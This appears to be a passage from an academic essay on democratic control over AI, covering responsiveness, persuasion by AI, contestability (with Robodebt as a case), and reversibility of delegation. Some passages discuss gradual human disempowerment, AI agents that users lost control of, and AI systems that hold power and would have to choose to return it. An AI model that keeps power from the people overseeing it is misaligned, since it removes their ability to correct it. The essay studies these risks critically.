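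The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that a government's continuing responsiveness to its citizens' preferences was a key characteristic of democracy. When majority preferences form a cycle, it is unclear what responsiveness requires, because whichever option the government picks, a majority prefers another. Ingham points out that any complete account of how a government should respond in such cases has at least one of three defects. It has the government treat citizens unequally, sometimes pick a policy that everyone thinks is worse than another, or sometimes drop one policy for another just after more people have come to prefer the first.

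In later work, Ingham argues that people can have control without a single popular will. Majorities can have control even when every option loses to another (Ingham, in *Social Choice and Popular Control*), and several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time (Ingham, in *Rule by Multiple Majorities*). The three blocs show how this could work. Suppose the official who sets AI policy needs the votes of two blocs to keep her job, and has adopted licences. If A and C both demanded a pause in return for their votes, she would order one. If B and C both demanded unrestricted development, she would allow it. Each pair can change the policy, although the pairs can't all get their way at once and no option is what the people as a whole want.

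### Whose opinions policy follows

The best-known test of responsiveness is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. They estimated support for each change among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and identified the positions of the main interest groups. They also checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

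Taken alone, the opinions of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page included all three groups in one statistical model, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion almost disappeared. Its coefficient was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. On their account, average citizens often got what they wanted, but mainly because richer people wanted it too.

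Critics replied that the two income groups seldom disagree. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposed changes. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that a statistical model has difficulty separating such similar opinions, and used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's model could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. In a reply excerpted on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page accepted that some of the criticism was sensible but restated their central finding.

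Bashir's objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.03. The figures of 53% and 47% are weak evidence of either group's influence. If a coin toss had settled each of the 185 disputes, both groups would have won about half of them without having any influence. To measure responsiveness, we would need cases in which one group changed its mind while the others did not, and these are rare.

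Newer studies have found that policy favours the better-off outside the United States too. *Not Just Money* (2021), by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, found this in Germany, where private money plays a much smaller part in politics. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared many countries in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024) and found the small advantage that the title describes. The inequality may therefore be smaller than Gilens and Page's coefficients suggest. All these studies concern governments that depended on most people's work and taxes, so they may overstate how responsive governments would be if AI did most of the work.

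### Opinion polls on AI and what governments have done

Polls in several countries have found large majorities in favor of regulating AI. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70% of respondents thought regulation was necessary.

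Questions about superintelligence get similar answers. In a British YouGov poll of January 2025, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. In an American poll that October, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Groups that campaign for limits on AI commissioned both polls, so we should be a little careful with the exact percentages.

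Government policy varies much more than these opinions. In the United States, national policy towards the leading laboratories rests largely on the voluntary accord of September 2026, although California and New York have passed laws. In Britain, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but postponed them once in government. The European Union has imposed legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. But the European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before most people had an opinion about such models, so the law's agreement with later polls is weak evidence that public opinion produced it.

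The gap between opinion and policy in America and Britain doesn't prove that their governments are unresponsive. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that 80% of the public favoured happened within four years only about 43% of the time, so a delay of a year or two is ordinary. People may also tell pollsters they want regulation without caring enough to change their vote. Politicians have sometimes reacted to loud opposition. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, after complaints from governors, parents' groups and others. It is hard to tell how much the senators were responding to the general public and how much to the governors.

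### What would count as public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Like the institute's later Pro-Human Declaration, it calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is only a few lines long and does not explain what would count as buy-in.

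One has to decide, for example, whether to count the world's people together or bloc by bloc. Suppose 44% of bloc A, 80% of B and 80% of C support lifting the prohibition. Worldwide support is then 68%, which is more than two thirds, but most people in A are opposed. Requiring a majority in every bloc would protect A, but it would also let just over a sixth of the world's people block something the rest wanted.

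The public must also be able to refuse. If laboratories had nearly finished a superintelligent system and would complete it whatever the result, a large vote in favour would show only that people agreed. A convincing test would need a way to keep the prohibition in force after a vote against lifting it. It might also require two votes, a year or more apart, on a question that both supporters and opponents had accepted as fair. A single poll would not be nearly enough, because support can depend on the wording and may not last.

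The condition about scientific consensus gives experts a separate veto, and some philosophers would rely on experts more generally. In *Global Governance*, Brock (2011) defends Responsive Democracy, the view that institutions should respond to people's interests even when these differ from what people say they want. A panel of experts might impose climate policies that voters would punish a politician for, and it could protect people who are not yet born. Brock adds that such a panel must be accountable to others. It could make better decisions about AI than a referendum would. But a panel that knew what was good for people might keep the same policy no matter how many of them changed their minds, so it would not be responsive in the sense used here.

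### AI systems as voting rules

AI systems can themselves be more or less responsive. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a system as a function *f* that turns an input *X* and the stated preferences of *n* stakeholders into an output *Y*:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

The paper's example is a chatbot that helps school students choose a university course. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to include scholarships and entry requirements, and eight institutions each want to be prominent. For each question a student asks, the chatbot works like a voting rule that selects one of the possible answers.

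Bachmann and colleagues propose testing such systems against standards from social choice theory. Two of these are:

- *Participation*: no stakeholder gets an output she likes less by stating her preferences than she would have got by staying silent.
- *Unanimity*: if every stakeholder prefers one available output to another, the system doesn't choose the other.

Suppose a small university asks the chatbot to mention its degree in game design. The chatbot infers that the university is short of students and leaves the degree out of an answer that would otherwise have included it. The university is worse off for having asked, so the chatbot has violated participation. The chatbot would violate unanimity if it left entry requirements out of a list of courses when it could have included them and every stakeholder preferred that.

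Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations, because a complicated and partly random system can't be expected to pass every time. With 200 questions and ten stakeholders, there are 2,000 cases in which to check participation. If a stakeholder does worse by speaking than by staying silent in 60 of them, the chatbot passes in 97% of cases. Unanimity is harder to check because there are too many possible answers to compare. A practical test compares the chatbot's answer with the one it gives when it ignores the stakeholders. If the stakeholders all prefer the second answer, taking their views into account has made things worse.

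A chatbot that ignored everyone could still do very well on these tests. Randomness aside, it would never violate participation, since speaking wouldn't change its answers, and the practical check of unanimity would compare two identical answers. Bachmann and colleagues notice the same problem with requiring equal treatment, which a system can satisfy by ignoring all stakeholders equally. We should therefore also change what the stakeholders ask for and see whether the answers change to match.

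In this model, the company that runs the system decides what *f* is, so it is not one of the stakeholders. It could stop taking their preferences into account the day after a successful test. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also want collective decisions at earlier stages, including whether anyone should build a system at all. Stakeholders could set conditions for its release by taking the median of their views. If five groups would accept at most 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10% harmful answers, the limit would be 1%. The strictest group could not lower it by demanding 0%, but if the middle group changed its limit to 0.7%, the overall limit would also fall to 0.7%.

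### Preferences that AI has shaped

Suppose the taxi driver spends the journey persuading his passenger to stay at his cousin's hotel. He would still take her anywhere she wanted, so he passes Ingham's test, but he has largely chosen the destination himself. The main objection to relying on responsiveness is that an AI company could similarly promise to do whatever the public wanted while its chatbots changed what the public wanted.

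AI systems are already persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use did so by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

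A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters talk to it, since voters can ignore it, whereas people in experiments have agreed to the conversation. Suppose 54% of voters support a pause, and a persuasive system changes the minds of one in five supporters who discuss it. If a fifth of supporters talk to the system, support falls to about 52%. If half do, it falls below 49% and the pause loses. Rival systems arguing for the pause might offset some of this loss if their owners had as much money and as many users.

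Not all persuasion is objectionable. The engineers who convinced bloc C that inspectors could verify a pause also changed its preferences, but they did so by giving it evidence. Persuasion is more worrying when a company with a stake in the decision makes false claims, or when people rarely hear the other side. Responsiveness is therefore worth much less when those who carry out the public's wishes also control how the public forms them.

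### Deliberating with the help of AI

AI could also help people work out what they want. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system simulates an election with these rankings to pick a statement. The members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

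The philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar think that AI can support democracy in such ways but must not take over its central tasks. They argue that people should set the agenda and form a common will largely by dealing with one another directly, because this is how they come to take each other's interests seriously. An AI system that correctly predicted their conclusions would not have the same value. The final choice must also come from a procedure simple enough for the losers to understand and challenge, or they have little reason to accept it. Even experts cannot fully follow how a large AI model reaches its results.

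The Habermas Machine partly meets this objection, because people write the opinions, criticise the drafts and can reject the result. But the machine generates the options, which gives whoever designs it some control over the agenda. It would be safer to let members add their own statements and to replace the simulated election with a real one.

Agreeing on a statement is also easier than settling a conflict of interests. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how Americans decided on an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, which affects who lives and who dies. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, but patients and donors' families gradually gained a say. The participants took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. AI might have drafted proposals faster, but people would still have had to bargain over how much each group should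 give up.

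## The power to contest decisions

Most people who need a kidney had no part in those ten years of bargaining. A patient who thinks the algorithm has treated her unfairly may care more about being able to object to its rules now than about having helped to write them. *Contestability* is the standing ability of those affected by a decision to challenge it before a body that can change it. People don't need a common goal to have this ability, so they might have it over AI even where they lack collective control. Philip Pettit, who argued that groups must sometimes overrule their majorities to stay coherent, has made contestability central to his theory of democracy.

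### Freedom and uncontrolled power

Pettit calls his theory republican, after a tradition he traces back to ancient Rome. On this view, a person is free in her choices only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The dictator with obedient AI might never interfere with her subjects, but they would still be unfree, because they could live as they liked only as long as she allowed it.

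A democratic state interferes with people too, for instance by taxing them. Pettit thinks this does not make them unfree if they control how it interferes. In one of his examples, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for it that evening and she refuses, she interferes with his choice but does not dominate him, since she is following his instructions.

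### Authors and editors

Pettit thinks people need two kinds of control over their government. Elections give them *authorial* control, because they choose the representatives who write the laws. Competition for votes gives parties a reason to look for policies people would support. But elections do not stop a majority, or a few insiders with money or connections, from passing policies that serve only themselves. People therefore also need *editorial* control, the ability to challenge decisions and have them amended.

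*Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004) describes three ways newspaper editors control what their authors write. They can reject or change an article. Authors who expect this may censor themselves, so the editors also influence articles they never touch. When an article needs no changes, the editors still share responsibility for it, because they could have stopped it. Citizens could have all three kinds of control over a ministry's new system for detecting fraud. A court might order changes, the ministry might drop the system's worst features for fear of the court, or citizens might let the system stand when they could have challenged it.

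A challenger has to argue that the decision lacks support from reasons that everyone in the society accepts as relevant, such as general prosperity, or the complaint that a policy makes life hard for people in the countryside. Her dislike of the decision is not such a reason, and neither is an advantage for her group over others. Pettit thinks a population can share reasons without having a collective will. He doubts that any large electorate could have one, because it could hardly meet the conditions for being an agent. Humanity does not meet those conditions either, so his theory suits humanity better than most theories do. It is unclear whether eight billion people share enough reasons about AI for the theory to apply.

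Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), in a passage quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 144*, bases democracy on people's ability to contest everything the government does, and not on their presumed consent. The book sets three requirements for effective contestation:

- *A basis*: officials decide for reasons that people can find out and dispute. If they merely strike a bargain between interest groups, a challenger has nothing to refute.
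- *A channel*: people have a way of raising complaints that works even for those with little money or influence.
- *A forum*: an impartial body hears the complaint and can get the decision changed.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit adds that people must share equally in control over the direction the state takes. Influence alone is not enough, because if every passenger on a bus could tug at the steering wheel, they would all influence its course, but the bus might end up in a ditch. *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (Pettit, 2025) proposes a test of whether people have equal and adequate control. Someone disappointed by a decision should have reason to think that it was just tough luck, not the work of people hostile or indifferent to her.

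Estlund (2014), in a review of *On the People's Terms*, objected that an equal share of control over a large country is tiny. The collective may control the state's power over me, but it doesn't follow that I do. In a 2025 handout, Pettit says that nobody can reasonably expect to control a government alone. That is true, but it doesn't show that an individual's small share makes her free. Contestation weakens the objection a little, because a single lawsuit sometimes changes a policy, while a single vote almost never does.

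### Objecting without agreeing on an alternative

Suppose the three blocs have adopted licences, and the licensing office writes criteria that only B's laboratories can meet. A objects that the criteria ignore safety, and C objects that they exclude its laboratories for no good reason. To contest the criteria, A and C only have to show that the reasons everyone accepts do not support them. A would prefer a pause and C would prefer no restrictions, but they do not have to agree on a replacement, so editorial control avoids part of the aggregation problem.

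The forum can run into the same problem, because several judges who vote on connected questions can contradict themselves as a group, like the court that had to rule on a breach of contract. The forum also cannot uphold a challenge merely because most people would prefer another option. The blocs' preferences form a cycle, so under that rule it would have to strike down all three options in turn.

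The effect of a successful challenge also depends on which rules apply afterwards. If the forum strikes down the licensing rules and nothing replaces them, laboratories can train whatever they like. C then gets its first choice and A its last, although A was on the winning side. The forum could instead leave the rules in force while the office revised them. That would protect A, but B's laboratories would keep their advantage until the revision was finished, and the office might not hurry to finish it.

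### Robodebt

People in Australia could contest an automated welfare scheme known as Robodebt, but their challenges took years to stop it. From 2015, the department that paid welfare benefits looked for overpayments by taking recipients' annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

Suppose, with simplified benefit rules, that a student earns nothing and claims benefits for the first thirteen fortnights of a year, then finds a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other thirteen. Averaging puts her income at $1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, she seems to have received $400 too much in each of the thirteen fortnights when she claimed. She gets a bill for $5,200, although she owes nothing.

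The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. According to a statement in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, there were more than 500,000 victims, presumably including people who received demands but did not pay. Some victims went without food or took their own lives, according to The New Daily (2026).

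People had strong legal grounds to challenge the debts, since an annual average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. But these grounds were hard to use in practice, because the early letters did not explain the calculation clearly and officials expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

The victims could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions and began to question averaging in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five rulings explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* reports a minister's later statement that the royal commission, a type of public inquiry, had counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal objected to averaging. That is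 about one case for every 900 people who lost money.

The forum was the weakest part. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the department from sending the same demand to the next person. The department neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor followed them. According to the commission's report, quoted in The Canberra Times, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal and made the cases public, so officials also avoided bad publicity by not appealing. The manager of the appeals branch had not read a key 2017 ruling. She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year, The New Daily (2023) reported.

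Fear of criticism did not restrain the government either. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the department cancelled her debt before the court could rule. Legal Aid then supported a second challenger, Deanna Amato. The government conceded her case in November 2019, and the court declared the government's demand for money invalid. That month the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

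Compensation took much longer. In November 2020 the government settled a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people, agreeing to repay $751 million plus $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's timeline. But SBS pointed out that this settlement did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of $3,800 each.

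The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists lawyers, the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that did not or could not stop the scheme. The commission was set up because the Labor Party had promised it before winning the 2022 election. Editorial control therefore depended on authorial control, since voters had to change the government before there could be a proper investigation of what had gone wrong. Several of the commission's recommendations aim to stop officials from ignoring tribunal rulings again, and the Australian Government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decisions.

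### Rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person must still be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but the article does not list them. Welfare agencies will usually rely on such a law.

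The word "alone" might have made the right easy to avoid, since an agency could have an employee approve whatever the computer proposed. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides. A February 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria involved a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because of her automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

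Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. People affected by a decision based on certain AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess welfare claims or job applications, can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A later amendment postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so the right may be of little practical use before then.

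In Pettit's terms, Article 86 provides a basis for a challenge but no forum. With the rights it grants, the student with the $5,200 bill could probably have found out within a few weeks that the agency had averaged her income. She would still have needed a tribunal to cancel the debt, and even if she won, the agency could have kept averaging everyone else's income.

### Who can afford to object

Most of Robodebt's victims never went to a tribunal, and large companies have much less trouble finding lawyers. If people can challenge AI rules in court, the AI laboratories may well be the ones who do so most. Richard Bellamy argues in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) that judicial review tends to favour those with the resources to use it, whereas everyone has one vote in an election. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, so judicial review may just move the decision from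 a large group of voters to a very small one.

Contestation can also protect existing arrangements. Suppose a licensing law for AI has to survive challenges in five forums, and each upholds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. The law then has only a 33% chance of surviving them all (0.8⁵). If laboratories can train without licences in the meantime, they gain from delay even if their challenges fail. Pettit, in *Dispersing Power within the State*, considers the complaint that many veto points lead to gridlock and argues that it is misdirected. Opponents gain less from delay if a new rule stays in force until somebody defeats it, though the rule may also do harm in that time if it turns out to be unlawful.

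A deeper objection concerns Pettit's proposal to give some decisions to bodies independent of politicians. For example, he suggests that a commission of experts and members of the public should set guidelines for criminal sentences, because politicians can win votes by exploiting a single horrific crime. In *Democracy Disfigured* (2014), Nadia Urbinati worries that such proposals replace citizens' equal political power with the judgment of supposedly impartial bodies. Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and Political Form*, also complains that Pettit leaves the people no role in transforming society. This is too harsh, since Pettit keeps elections and wants the people to control the constitution as well. But it is a good objection to anyone who offers contestability as a complete substitute for humanity's collective control, because a public that could only object might never get a good AI treaty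 started, even if it could block a bad one.

John McCormick would counter the power of elites by giving ordinary people a stronger veto. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), he proposes that the United States choose 51 citizens by lot each year, excluding the wealthy and political elites. During their year in office, they could together veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, without needing money or lawyers. They could also call a referendum to put forward a proposal of their own. With only one veto of each kind, they would probably save each for something important, but a company might persuade them to use one on an AI safety law.

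Other remedies make it easier to object. In a class action, thousands of people with small claims can share the same lawyers, and a public advocate can bring a case for people who would never bring one themselves. Victoria Legal Aid did something like this for Masterton and Amato. Article 80 of the EU's data protection regulation lets people have a non-profit organisation complain on their behalf. *Political Parties and Republican Democracy* argues that parties are also essential for contesting decisions, and Labor's promise of a royal commission supports this.

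People must also learn that there is something to object to. In *Making democratic contestation possible*, Girard (2015) argues that having many competing media outlets is not enough for this, and that the media must also be independent and follow suitable standards. But news reports could not make up for a weak forum in Australia, where three years of bad publicity failed to stop Robodebt.

### Harm without a wrong decision

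An appeal normally concerns one decision, but gradual disempowerment could result from many decisions that are each easy to defend. Suppose that every year a ministry transfers to AI systems a tenth of the decisions its staff still make, and each time shows that the AI is cheaper and at least as accurate. After ten years its staff make 35% of the decisions they made at the start, and after twenty years 12%. A court that reviewed any one of these transfers would probably find it reasonable. Similarly, an employee dismissed by one of the ten firms in the invented economy could take it to a tribunal, but the firm could show that keeping its staff would have cost it 4.2 million a year.

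Part of the remedy is to let people challenge whole systems. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to predict welfare fraud. Civil rights groups brought the case, and they did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person. The court held that the legislation failed to protect privacy adequately, partly because the system was opaque. If someone had been able to bring a similar case against income averaging in 2017, a ruling that bound the department might have spared hundreds of thousands of people.

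Drift across many systems or firms is harder to challenge, because no single body is responsible for it. Environmental law offers a partial model, since planners in many countries must consider a project's effects together with those of other projects. A public advocate could ask a court to consider together all the decisions a ministry has transferred to AI. But the court would need a standard for how much was too much, and judges should not have to invent one. A legislature would first have to set it, for example by requiring that people make at least half of the decisions to withdraw someone's benefits. People would therefore need some authorial control before they could contest the drift.

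Many people affected by AI have nowhere to contest decisions about it. If country B licenses a dangerous training run, a family in country C may have good reasons to object but no court to turn to, because B's courts need not hear foreigners and no international court could make B stop. A treaty could create such a court, but B would have to accept it.

### When AI judges the appeals

If people use AI to write their appeals, agencies may need AI to read them. This could help the poorest claimants most, since they might get an answer within days and would not need a lawyer. But the system that reviews an appeal may make the same mistakes as the system that made the original decision.

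Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, 10,000 of which are wrong, and all the victims appeal. If the reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 1,000 people are left with a wrong decision. If the reviewer is a similar AI model that repeats 60% of the first system's errors, 6,000 people are left with one. These people may be worse off than if nobody had reviewed their cases, because officials will now assume that the decisions are sound.

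Using a different company's model might help, though models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Human reviewers would be more independent if they had time to read the file and did not see the AI's recommendation first. An agency that can't afford to have people hear every appeal could have them rehear a random sample. If AI had rejected 20,000 appeals, and human judges disagreed with it in 50 out of a sample of 500, then human judges would probably overturn about 2,000 of the rejections if they heard them all. But the judges would need the power to suspend the system when they found too many errors. Otherwise the agency could correct the 50 cases in the sample and leave the other errors in place, much as the Australian department accepted its defeats at the tribunal and went on averaging.

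## The capacity to reverse course

If judges suspended the agency's AI system, people would have to take over its work. An agency that had dismissed its caseworkers years earlier could not do this, so the judges might well leave the faulty system running. *Reversibility* is the continued ability to undo a delegation or a policy without excessive harm or expense. One could propose it as the test of whether humanity is in control. By this test, humanity remains in control however much people hand over to AI, as long as they can still take it back.

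*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes close to this view. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI, or delegating to it for a time, does not by itself meet this definition. This seems sensible, since people constantly delegate without losing control, as when they hire a lawyer they can dismiss.

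The proposal has to specify who can take back delegated power. The dictator with obedient AI can undo any delegation, but her subjects have no way to do so.

### What it takes to undo a delegation

To undo a delegation, people must notice that something is wrong, decide to change it, have the skills and means to take over, and act before the change becomes impractical. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 41% (0.8⁴). Making one step certain would raise that chance to 51%.

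People may fail to notice in time because information arrives late, as it did in the Australian breach, or they may notice in time but be unable to decide. Chin and colleagues list several ways to lose the ability to set or change goals, including a group's inability to come together and choose.

People can usually take back control from an AI only if the means to do so existed before anything went wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines incidents in which people lost control of AI agents. Those who regained it generally did so from outside the program they had been using, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, the police entering an apartment. The paper concludes that people can undo an action only if the designers preserved what undoing it requires. If an agent can only move files to a bin, for example, its user can restore them, but an "undo" button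 added later won't bring back files the agent has deleted.

### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that someone who expects to learn more later has a reason to avoid irreversible choices now, even if she doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. The advantage of being able to respond to new information is called *option value*.

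Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to hand its benefit decisions to an AI system. The system would save 10 million in the first year. In the second year, there is a 70% chance that it saves another 10 million and a 30% chance that it causes 40 million in damage. The ministry will learn which outcome to expect at the start of the second year, perhaps from other countries that use the system.

| | First year | Second year if the system is good (70%) | Second year if it is harmful (30%) | Expected total |
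|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible handover now | 10 | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Reversible handover now | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17 |

Waiting is worth 7 million, more than the 5 million from an irreversible handover. An official who forgot that she would learn more would compare the irreversible handover with doing nothing, which is worth 0, and go ahead. A reversible handover is worth 10 million more than waiting, so the ministry should be willing to pay up to that much to make the handover reversible, for instance by keeping caseworkers in practice.

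If undoing the handover costs *c* million, a reversible handover is worth 0.3 × (40 − *c*) million more than an irreversible one. This advantage falls to zero when *c* reaches 40, because undoing the handover would then cost the ministry as much as the damage it avoids. A delegation can therefore become irreversible in practice even though the law still allows anyone to end it.

Option value doesn't always favour waiting. If the system saved 15 million in the first year, even the irreversible handover would be worth 10 million, which is more than 7 million. And if the ministry could learn about the system only by using it, it would do better to try the system on a small scale than to wait.

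### Collingridge's dilemma

The example assumes that reversing course is still practical once people have the information. David Collingridge doubted this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads. Nobody at the time could have foreseen how cars would change cities, which are now hard to rebuild.

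Collingridge thought control was still possible. Since better forecasts were unlikely, he recommended choosing technologies that people could easily correct and avoiding dependence on any one of them.

AI may make the dilemma less severe in one way, because a company can update a model for all its users in an afternoon, whereas a motorway can't be changed so quickly. But people also have less time between knowing too little about AI and depending on it too much. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. He points out that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

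### Do people lose the skills they would need?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI system can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction (795) and the three months after (648). The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

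This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The later period included more men, but this can't explain the fall, because men are more likely to have adenomas and so should have raised the detection rate.

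Critics also argue that other measures did not decline significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is a good point about advanced adenomas, whose average number per examination hardly changed. It is less convincing about adenomas in general, because their average number fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to rule out chance.

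A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing reversal, because it withdrew the AI after introducing it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and recorded how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
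|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect on the Polish doctors may have been temporary, since they were still using AI for their other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work. But the trial can't rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and they may have improved simply through practice.

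Experiments outside medicine have found effects within a single session. In a reading test with 168 participants, described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), those who had just lost their AI assistant solved 76% of the final problems, against 89% for those who never had one, and skipped more of them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. It also cites an experiment in high-school mathematics in which an AI tutor that guided students largely avoided the harm done by unrestricted AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, likewise finds that nobody has yet established how large or lasting the effects are.

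The evidence that AI makes existing experts permanently worse is therefore weak. But it concerns people who kept doing the work, such as the doctors, who still held the instrument and examined the bowel themselves. If a ministry lets AI make its decisions for twenty years and trains no new experts, its old ones will have retired, and studies of how well experts keep their skills don't cover that problem.

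### Why lost agency may not come back

RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover their agency once AI systems had taken over most decisions. The systems would be in control, so they would have to choose to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it. And removing AI from all the institutions that relied on it would be very costly and complicated.

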